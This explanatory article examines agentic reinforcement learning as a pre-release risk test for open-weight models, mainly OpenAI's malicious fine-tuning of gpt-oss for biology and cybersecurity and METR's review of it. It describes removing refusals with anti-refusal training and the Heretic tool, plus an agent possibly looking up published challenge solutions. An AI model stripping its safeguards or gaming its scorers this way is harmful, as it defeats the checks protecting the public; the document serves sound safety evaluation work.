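# Training an open-weight model to act as an agent before release: agentic reinforcement learning as a release test

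## What it means to train a model as part of testing it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it and train it further. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight language models. Before a release, developers usually test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They usually give the model questions and tasks without training it further, and record the scores. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure called malicious fine-tuning, and then tested the result.

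Agentic reinforcement learning is the form of training most directly relevant to such tests. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser and responding to the results. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the agentic form from older training that treated a language model as a generator of single replies. It describes the model as a decision-maker whose action at each step changes the situation it faces at the next.

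### Why testing the released version falls short

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a version that turns out badly. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Users can switch off any filter that ships alongside the weights, and they can also remove the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests.

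*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a report carried by The Irish Times in May 2026, describes how Financial Times journalists removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a program called Heretic and no specialist hardware. Heretic's creator told them that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By his count, people had used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that its models undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch, but those evaluations are reassuring only if they also cover altered models.

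Developers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering, so far with modest success. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences confirmed by second parties resist several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Even a defence that held for thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and some tens of dollars to break.

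Refusals also distort measurements of what a model can do. Human experts score about 20% on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, but after further training by OpenAI it outscored the experts. The zero therefore didn't measure what the model knew, and refusal rates alone wouldn't have shown what skills an outsider might add later. Yet when Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

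### Three kinds of elicitation

Elicitation is testers' term for bringing out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes methods ranging from carefully written prompts to outside tools. For open-weight models, elicitation also includes further training. Testing that falls short of what the model could do is called under-elicitation, and it makes the model look safer than it is.

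Under-elicitation is hard to detect because a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the tester gave up early. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, mentions numerous cases in which people drew out abilities that had gone unnoticed, sometimes long after a model's release. It studies the problem using models trained to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password, so the researchers knew in advance what a good test should find. Evaluators testing a real candidate don't know this. The best they can do is try harder and see whether the score changes, or allow for a gap between the score and the model's ability, as the *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, was already advising in 2024.

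An evaluator's mildest option is to leave the weights alone and improve the prompts and the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* lists programs that pass information between several copies of a model, and methods that generate many candidate solutions and pick one. These techniques cost little, and many of them work on closed models too. But they cannot teach the model anything lasting, and a model that refuses will often keep refusing.

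Anti-refusal training does change the weights, with the narrow aim of making the model comply. Wallace and colleagues ran a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on a general science benchmark held up. Such training produces a helpful-only variant and uncovers ability that refusals had hidden, so its effect depends on how much the model refused before. gpt-oss had never refused on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the training had no hidden ability to uncover there.

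Capability training aims to make the model better at the task itself. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded solutions, so a person or another model must already be able to do the task. Agentic reinforcement learning doesn't need these demonstrations, because the model learns from its own attempts in an environment that can score them. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, draws this contrast explicitly. This kind of training is also the most expensive of the three, and the return is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues did not expect a dramatic general improvement, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so they looked for targeted gains. A model with less of that training may have more room to improve.

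An evaluator who applies both kinds of training should measure the model after each one. Otherwise, a score increase that comes only from greater compliance will look like new skill.

### The training loop

An environment bundles a task, the tools for it and an automatic scorer. Take a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string on a target machine. The training software gives the model its instructions and the task. The model reasons, then issues an action, perhaps a command that lists the files on the machine. The software runs the command in a sealed container and adds the output to the text that the model sees. The model acts again on the strength of that output, and so on until it submits an answer or runs out of time. One complete attempt is a rollout. In the notation of *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution*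 (2025), the record it leaves is a trajectory

τ = (I, q, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ)

where I is the instruction, q the task, each a an action by the model and each o an observation that the tools return.

In the simplest case, the score R(τ) is 1 if the submitted string matches the flag and 0 if not. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses a more elaborate scorer, which ends a rollout with a score of −1 as soon as the model makes a malformed tool call and judges the outcome only of rollouts that end normally. This saves computing time and discourages malformed calls.

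The aim of training is to find weights θ that make the expected score as high as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

The expectation is over the tasks in the training set and the rollouts that a model with weights θ would produce on them, since the same model can act differently each time it attempts a task. With pass/fail scoring, J(θ) is the model's average success rate.

Nobody can compute J(θ) exactly, and the training software cannot trace how a change in the weights would alter the behaviour of a terminal or a website. It does not have to. The tools' responses do not depend on θ except through the actions that prompted them, so the direction of improvement comes out as

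∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | everything before aₜ)]

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to an action. In words: run the model, and make the actions in each rollout more likely in proportion to that rollout's score.

Raw scores are a noisy guide. A success on an easy task, where the model nearly always succeeds, carries little information. Most methods therefore replace R(τ) by an advantage, which expresses how much better a rollout did than one would have expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to supply the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model and saves a good deal of memory and computation. It has the model attempt the same task G times and compares the attempts with each other. If r₁ to r_G are the scores, the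 advantage of attempt i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model attempts one challenge 8 times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then makes everything the model did in the two successful rollouts more likely and everything it did in the six failures somewhat less likely. A useless detour in a successful rollout gets the same advantage as the decisive command, so training needs many repetitions to separate the two.

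GRPO has two ways to keep a single update from changing the model too much. It clips the gain from moving any token's probability away from its value when the model produced the rollout, and in its original form it also penalizes drift from a reference version of the model. After the update, the software draws new tasks, the updated model produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. A rare success on a hard task therefore has a strong effect on the weights, which suits a test meant to find a model's upper limit.

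### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0 and the standard deviation is also 0, so the formula becomes 0/0. In practice, the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, so every advantage is exactly zero. The eight attempts use computing time, but the model learns nothing from them. The same happens when all eight succeed, but that hardly matters because the model can already do the task.

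Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, put numbers on how often a task yields something to learn from. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

which is roughly G × p when p is small. The table works this out for groups of 8 and for two sizes that DeepSeek has used, 16 attempts per question in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

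| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 16 attempts | Useful groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

Larger groups help but require more compute. DeepSeek trained on questions that the model answered in one go, whereas an agent may need an hour and a running virtual machine for each attempt.

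Researchers use the term "learning cliff" for the range of task difficulty where every attempt fails. *HDPO* (2026) explains that the model learns directly only from tasks of moderate difficulty, and improves on harder ones only if what it learns from easier tasks happens to transfer. This is a problem for a release test because the environments that would be most alarming to see solved, such as a long attack across a whole network, tend to be the ones where the untrained candidate scores zero. Training only on those environments produces a flat learning curve, which is very weak evidence about what the model could learn to do.

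When every attempt at a task scores zero, evaluators can make some success possible by adding easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones, giving credit for intermediate steps, or putting hints and partial solutions in the prompt during training and removing them for the final test. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) uses hints so that a group of attempts that would all have scored zero includes some successes.

Hints take skill to use well. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on simulated household tasks, with a stronger model writing and revising the hints as training went on. Tested without hints, the small model succeeded on 93.9% of tasks, against 86.7% after the same kind of training without hints. It succeeded on only 78.6% when trained with a fixed set of hints from an earlier project, and on 86.0% when every training group received hints, apparently because it never practised without them.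 An evaluator with poor hints could therefore get a worse result than plain training would give, and probably wouldn't know it. No human wrote or adjusted the hints during the run, which is the more worrying finding for anyone relying on this work being difficult.

### What a run needs, and whose effort it imitates

This kind of training run requires the weights, computing power, environments, scorers, training software and people who know how to put them together. The developer has the weights before release, but an outside tester can train the model only if the developer shares them or offers a way to train it remotely.

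Rollouts use much of the computing power. In the first 8,200 steps of one DeepSeek-R1 run, the model made about 4.2 million attempts, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That run started from a model with no earlier fine-tuning, and a test on a finished model can be far shorter. Outsiders who train coding agents from open weights measure this computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

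Training environments may be scarcer than processors. Wallace and colleagues list the limited size and variety of their training tasks as the first reason they might have fallen short of the model's maximum capability, and note that collecting frontier tasks takes experts in the field. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the difficulty of getting training data holds attackers back. Some tasks also have to be held out of training, or the final score will measure memorization. The scoring needs protection too, because an agent with web access may find a published solution, and an automatic check will count that as skill.

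The training software has to run many agents and their tools at once and use the scores to update the weights. Staff have to choose the learning rate, the number of steps and the mix of tasks, and a poor choice can produce the same low scores as an incapable model. Trying every combination costs too much for anyone, so the result depends partly on the staff's judgement, whether or not the evaluator reports it.

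How much of this training is enough depends on whose effort the test is meant to imitate. Wallace and colleagues had in mind an adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure budget in US dollars for GPU-hours, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Someone who runs Heretic on a home computer is a very different adversary, and anti-refusal training alone would be a fair imitation of what that person could do. Between the two are small companies and research groups with a few skilled people and a moderate budget. Their number is hard to estimate, and their tools keep improving after the weights are released. A candidate model that looks harmless when modified by a hobbyist may be dangerous when modified by a well-funded team, so the developer has to decide before release which of these adversaries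 to plan for.

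## OpenAI's training runs on gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights and published a paper in which Wallace and colleagues describe trying to make the model dangerous before its release. Eric Wallace called the work a "first of its kind safety analysis" in a post that Infosecurity Magazine reproduced. The 2025 abstract ends by stating that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract of the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ends instead by stating that the results led Wallace and colleagues to believe the net new harm from the release is limited. That is a larger claim, because the experiments measured test scores, not harm.

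OpenAI judges such scores by its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the level called High when it could give novices enough real help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology that summer. It had rated o3, a strong reasoning model that it served only from its own computers, below High in both biology and cybersecurity. o3 therefore became the point of comparison, since a gpt-oss that stayed below o3 after the extra training would presumably be below High as well. This argument depends on o3's rating being correct, and OpenAI has not published the scores that would mark High, as METR (2025) pointed out in its review of the runs.

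### The adversary and the budget

The runs simulate what the skilled team described earlier could do with its seven-figure compute budget. Such a team could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but could not have built the model from scratch.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run for the larger model took 2.1 million Nvidia H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, that comes to $4.2 million. The adversary's budget could therefore be about as large as the cost of the original run, so what the adversary lacks must mostly be know-how, data and money for the experiments that precede a successful run.

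OpenAI's own staff played the role of this team. They started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and continued its reinforcement learning with the software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, at the model's highest reasoning setting. Few outsiders had software that good in 2025, so in this respect the test was probably harsher than a real attack. It's impossible to tell whether the same is true of compute, because Wallace and colleagues don't report how many GPU-hours they used, and OpenAI's model card lists cost estimates as a matter for follow-up. One of their two questions was how easily someone could repeat the elicitation after release, and without a cost estimate it is only partly answered.

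The definition of High concerns novices, and a team with millions of dollars and its own training software is not made up of novices. The definition can still apply if a skilled team trains the model and passes it to novices who could not have trained it themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, which is one reason the trained model gives an upper estimate of the help a novice could get.

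OpenAI left self-improvement out of the training because gpt-oss was not close to High in that category. Wallace and colleagues also thought that further training was unlikely to raise the model's agentic abilities much, because the main training run had already included many software-engineering and research tasks. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer working as an assistant would, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.

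OpenAI tested the released version and a helpful-only version on its self-improvement benchmarks. At its highest reasoning setting, the released model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. It also came within two percentage points of o4-mini, a smaller closed OpenAI model, on a test of reproducing code changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made. These scores support the judgement that the model was far from High. OpenAI ran no experiment to check its forecast that further training would not have changed much.

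### Biology

gpt-oss could already use a web browser, but OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on biology-risk tests considerably, so Wallace and colleagues concentrated on that. Their run trained the model to alternate between reasoning, calling the browser and reading what came back. This is agentic reinforcement learning in the full sense, although the task at the end of a rollout is often just a question to answer.

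OpenAI trained gpt-oss on public question sets in biology and chemistry and on internal ones, which included material on unwritten laboratory know-how made with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. It also reused browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, its web-research product, and added the anti-refusal data.

Early experiments showed that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to identify them. Creating this data takes little work because inserting an error also produces the correct answer. An outsider with access to a stronger model could copy the method.

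OpenAI measured the result with four in-house evaluations. The table gives the human baselines from the paper and the model card, and shows how the trained model compared with them and with other models.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Human baseline | gpt-oss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Above the baseline; below o3; within noise of three other open models |
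| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to practitioners | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' consensus answer) | Between the two baselines; about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding the error in a published laboratory protocol | 42% (median expert); 54% | Below both baselines; below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same skill on protocols that are not online | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the baseline; below o3; clearly above other open models |

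The baselines are less reliable than they look. Wallace and colleagues describe 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile expert score, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus score. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took that test and twelve took TroubleshootingBench, where the 80th percentile depends on the two or three highest scorers. The paper puts the trained model one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but the model card, which tests the release version, puts o3 ahead there too, so these results don't support ranking the two models on that test.

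Even after the targeted training, gpt-oss remained weakest on protocol errors, and it and o3 each fell short of the human baselines on both protocol tests. If a model had exceeded those baselines, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue for staying below High.

Refusals account for part of the improvement elsewhere, most clearly on the long-form questions, where the released model had scored zero. In explaining their cybersecurity results, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to anti-refusal training and the browser. The specialised data, which took experts to assemble, apparently added less. Scarce data may therefore protect a released model less than some people hope, because someone who removes the refusals and adds a decent browser gets much of the benefit for a small part of the effort.

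### Comparisons with other open models

OpenAI gave extra importance to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available, because it could not recall the weights. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all open-weight models from Chinese companies. The trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, though its lead was often small. It was level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. TroubleshootingBench was the only test on which it led the other open models by a statistically significant margin, and the untrained gpt-oss also had a significant lead there. When Wallace and colleagues removed the released gpt-oss's browser to compare it with the other models on equal terms, at least one of them scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

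The competing open models got no malicious fine-tuning and no browser, only prompts designed to get around their refusals. Wallace and colleagues say that this understates the worst those models could do. To partly make up for it, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The unequal treatment makes the estimate of marginal risk, the risk added by releasing gpt-oss, conservative, because giving the other open models the same training would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead.

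If Kimi K2 could have gained as much from a browser and anti-refusal training as gpt-oss did, then the absolute risk from open models was already higher than the scores suggest, and a small addition to it is less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could bring open models to the High capability threshold. OpenAI began its tests with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main rival, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through and closed much of the gap with gpt-oss.

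### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. Three cover knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens, methods in molecular biology, and troubleshooting virology experiments. The fourth, World-Class Biology, is a set of 70 open questions that only a few specialists could be expected to answer. Averaged over the four tests, the trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released too late for SecureBio to include.

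A score close to o3's is high. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% on the full test and did better than 94% of the experts on the same questions. gpt-oss cannot read images, so SecureBio gave every model only the 101 questions that don't require them, and these scores are not directly comparable with those on the full test. Still, a model can evidently beat most virologists at a written test of laboratory troubleshooting and remain below High in OpenAI's judgement.

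The model card also covers SecureBio's work beyond these written tests, including agent tasks and manual probing. OpenAI reports that in this work the trained gpt-oss was generally better than the untrained DeepSeek model but below o3 in overall reliability and depth. This is compatible with the equal averages, because written tests mostly measure knowledge, and longer tasks probably expose unreliability that a single answer doesn't show.

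### Two attempts to find more in biology

OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training text and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, whose biology datasets had not been cut, and compared the two models. The models scored alike on both general and biology benchmarks. The researchers conclude that an adversary may not get quick gains by putting biology text back. But the comparison concerns the halved datasets. They did not test restoring the documents removed as hazardous, which they acknowledge could bring gains that reinforcement learning cannot. This gap matters because they think many harmful abilities come more from combining knowledge of the world than from reasoning.

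OpenAI also tried using more computation per question by having the model answer each Tacit Knowledge question k times independently and taking the most common answer. Scores did not rise as k grew. Voting corrects only random slips. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The flat scores therefore suggest that the model missed most of the remaining questions because it did not know the answers.

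### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who automate their own operations. Those attackers need a model that can do the work itself, not only give good advice, so the cybersecurity run is the more important of the two for readers interested in agents.

Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions and sorted them by difficulty into high school, collegiate and professional sets, leaving some uncategorized. They trained the model on 264 challenges from every set except the professional one, covering cryptography, reverse engineering, web applications and other standard subjects. In each rollout the model worked in a sealed terminal with security tools already installed, and it could also use a browser.

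The team used Cybench, a public benchmark of similar challenges, for early stopping, after removing any challenges that overlapped with their own. Early stopping means periodically testing the model on tasks outside the training set and ending the run when that score stops improving, before the model starts to memorize its training tasks. The team kept the professional challenges out of both training and stopping decisions so that the final score on them would be uncontaminated.

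Wallace and colleagues tried to keep the model from looking up published solutions. They had o3 search for every site that hosted solutions or source code for the challenges, repeated the search a few times, and blocked all the domains it found. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, but did not filter by name for a few challenges named after ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating. The model may still have read solutions during its original training, which a blocklist cannot undo. Remembered solutions would make the model look more capable than it is, which is less dangerous in a safety test than making it look less capable.

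Training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the confidence intervals of the original model's score. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In the model card, OpenAI puts the gap at three percentage points and calls the two comparable.

The size of the gain depends partly on how OpenAI counts. It runs 16 rollouts per challenge and reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

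pass@12 = 1 − (1 − p)¹²

The pass@12 metric is good at detecting rare successes, but it largely hides gains in reliability. A challenge that the model solves 10% of the time scores 72%, and one that it solves 30% of the time scores 99%. If training had doubled the success rate on the second challenge to 60%, its score would have risen by little more than one point. Yet an attacker who needed ten such steps to succeed in a row would be about a thousand times more likely to get through.

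The error bars are also too narrow. Wallace and colleagues label them 95% intervals but cut off 5% at each end, which makes them 90% intervals. They resample the attempts within each challenge but keep the set of challenges fixed, so the bars do not reflect chance in which challenges were chosen for the test. Correct intervals would make the small gain even harder to distinguish from zero.

OpenAI also tested the model on five cyber ranges, emulated networks in which an agent must chain several steps into a complete operation. Wallace and colleagues rate four of them easy and one medium. Without help, every model scored 0%, including o3. In some runs, OpenAI also gave the model a rough plan or part of the code for a solution. Wallace and colleagues write that models scored 0% unless they had hints, while OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The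 paper has no human baseline here, but Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity even after this training.

### Other methods and many more attempts

Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, but they also tried other methods on the professional challenges. For supervised fine-tuning, they had an internal precursor of o3 attempt the high school and uncategorized challenges, then trained gpt-oss to imitate the successful solutions. Because a model can learn badly from text in a style unlike its own, they also tried having gpt-oss rewrite the solutions in its own words first, but neither version helped.

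They then had the model generate k possible tool calls at every step and pick the one it rated best, a technique they call internal best-of-k. This brought only a minor improvement. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

The remaining option was persistence. An attacker can run the same model on the same target again and again, and unlike a biologist with a doubtful answer, finds out at once whether an attempt worked. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores they had:

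pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt and α describes how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and each further attempt adds less. Setting the score to 75 and solving for k gives

k = (ln 0.25 / ln(1 − p))^(1/α)

With p at 5%, reaching 75% takes 27 tries if the attempts are independent and about 730 if α is 0.5. The paper's fit gave 367 tries for the professional challenges.

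The paper calls the estimate naive, and it is a long extrapolation. If the curve rests on the 16 rollouts per challenge that OpenAI describes in the model card, 367 attempts is about 23 times as many as were measured. The formula also assumes that enough attempts would solve every challenge. Some challenges may be beyond the model however often it tries, in which case the true curve would level off and might never reach 75%. The paper is not quite consistent about the target, since one caption refers to hundreds of attempts to reach 50%.

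Whether an estimated 367 attempts would deter an attacker depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues point out that hundreds of attempts would probably deter someone trying to attack a live system unnoticed. But a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws can work on a private copy, where nobody sees the failures and each one uses only compute. For that kind of attack, needing hundreds of attempts would mostly increase the compute required rather than prevent the attack.

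### Had earlier training used up the gains?

Wallace and colleagues argue that the cybersecurity scores stayed flat because the methods that had raised the biology scores could do little there. Anti-refusal training did not help because there were no refusals to remove. A classifier model that checked the rollouts found that gpt-oss did not try to use its browser in 74% of them, and that browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. This part of the explanation is well supported.

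OpenAI's other findings are more doubtful. It reports that most failures came from weak general agentic skills and had little to do with security. The model misjudged the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, garbled tool calls, made poor use of hints, dropped promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. Since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent, OpenAI was not surprised that security training added so little.

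But the listed failures suggest that the earlier training had not exhausted the possible gains. Reinforcement learning can teach a model not to waste an hour on a slow command, because rollouts that avoid doing so score better. If the earlier training had exhausted gains of this kind, such failures should have become rare. The paper does not report how often each failure occurred, and its conclusion that the gains were used up rests mainly on the new run finding none.

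A shortage of training tasks would also explain this result. At the 32 tasks per step that DeepSeek used for R1, a run would go through all 264 challenges in just over eight steps. Many of the challenges probably taught the model nothing, because a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail produces no update. The training set included high school challenges, which OpenAI had stopped reporting because they were too easy to be informative. Wallace and colleagues list too little training data as their first limitation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there was little left to gain.

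The paper omits the trained model's scores on the high school and collegiate challenges because the model had trained on them. That is correct for measuring capability, but the scores could have helped to decide between the explanations. A large rise on those challenges with none on the professional ones would have pointed to too few tasks. No rise on either would have supported the paper's explanation or suggested a badly tuned run.

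If the failures were general, the obvious experiment was to train gpt-oss for general skill on long tasks that reward managing time, recovering from errors and keeping to a plan, and then repeat the security tests. Wallace and colleagues did not do this in either run. They also left out self-improvement, the category closest to general autonomy, because they expected little from it. Both this omission and the explanation for the cybersecurity result rest on the untested belief that a seven-figure budget cannot make gpt-oss a much better general agent. If that belief is wrong, the paper's worst-case estimate is too low for both cybersecurity and self-improvement.

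There are reasons to think it was right in 2025. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on a wide range of coding and reasoning problems, using techniques similar to those it used for o3, and the model came close to o4-mini on coding and tool use. An outsider with less experience and worse software might well have added little by training it further. General agent training is also expensive because its rollouts are long.

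The Decoder later reported, however, that the UK AI Security Institute regards the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That agrees with Wallace and colleagues about where the bottleneck lies, but suggests they chose the wrong training tasks for finding a worst case. Someone who wants a dangerous security agent may do better to train a good general agent first, on software tasks that raise no suspicion and require no expertise in attacks. The paper acknowledges that dangerous ability can arise as a by-product of harmless training. But, as METR notes, OpenAI's adversary model excludes a better-funded company that retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result. Others have since trained models for security directly, including the seven-person team behind Feyospace-v1.

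The cybersecurity run is therefore decent evidence that training gpt-oss on 264 short puzzles improves it little, but only weak evidence of how capable an agent it could become.

### Limits the authors state, and the date of the result

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other ways they may have stopped short. Their security data covered cryptography well but contained no real-world zero-days, which are flaws in actual software that its makers don't yet know about. Their scaffolds were basic, with little more than a terminal or a browser, although others had already shown that agents do better when they keep better track of their progress and hand parts of the work to sub-agents. They mention specialised security software and combinations of several models as further options. In the model card, OpenAI describes its capture-the-flag scores as likely lower bounds for similar reasons.

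OpenAI also lists sources of noise in its comparison with other models. Confidence intervals are several points wide on some tests, especially the agentic ones, and which model leads depends on the test. OpenAI didn't have the capacity to train every rival, but it expects that most differences in setup favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that scored higher anyway was probably better. The comparison also covers only test scores, although a model that is easier to run or fine-tune, or that makes fewer things up, could be more useful to an attacker at the same score.

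Every model in the comparison was available by the middle of 2025, and some of the paper's general statements, such as that existing frontier models were solidly below High in cybersecurity, describe that time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the UK institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks in the spring of 2026. Those tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the figure can't be compared with the gpt-oss scores, but it shows that mid-2025 results were far from the limit for language models. In biology, *SecureBio's GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a much later OpenAI model, which SecureBio also tested in a helpful-only version. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio found a checkpoint that beat every model it had previously tested on its virology questions.

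The scores for gpt-oss itself show what OpenAI achieved with the tools it had that summer. It used o3 to insert the errors into the laboratory protocols and a precursor of o3 to write the model solutions for the security challenges. The gpt-oss weights are still public, and anyone who trains them now can use a stronger model for both tasks.

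## METR's review of the gpt-oss runs, and whether they can be repeated

OpenAI planned, ran and scored the gpt-oss training runs itself, so only outsiders can independently check whether it tried hard enough. Before the release, it asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to review its method. Kang is a researcher who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. METR published its own account of the review in October 2025, eleven weeks after the weights came out.

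METR's reviewers worked from documents OpenAI sent them: an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini after a preliminary round of malicious fine-tuning. They could then question the researchers in a session that, according to OpenAI, lasted one hour. The documents included no gpt-oss transcripts because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments later, after receiving the reviewers' advice.

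A reviewer in this position can notice that the training data don't resemble the test, that the assumed attacker has too little money, or that a benchmark is unsound. Only another run would show whether a higher learning rate or twice as many tasks would have produced a more capable model. The transcripts also came from a different model, which may fail in different ways. METR calls its scope intentionally narrow, and it assessed neither the model's overall capabilities nor the merits of releasing the weights. It never states whether it agrees that gpt-oss falls below High.

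OpenAI accepted only recommendations about better elicitation or additional evaluations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that its staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. The time limit probably ruled out a long stretch of general agent training, which was the experiment most needed after the flat cybersecurity result.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It reports making one material edit at OpenAI's request, which it says did not change its conclusions. The edit removed a passage comparing the early draft of the paper with the published version, and OpenAI regards the contents of drafts as confidential. The passage concerned the criteria for High, the subject on which the two organisations disagreed most.

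### What METR asked for

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table sets those six against what OpenAI did.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check further that ProtocolQA gives robust results | Fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance, and reran every model |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
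| Plot how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computation | Published such plots |
| State what compute, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Described an attacker in the paper |
| Report refusals before and after training, and separate them from inability | Showed results for a version with anti-refusal training only |
| Publish and justify the criteria for High, including the use of ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

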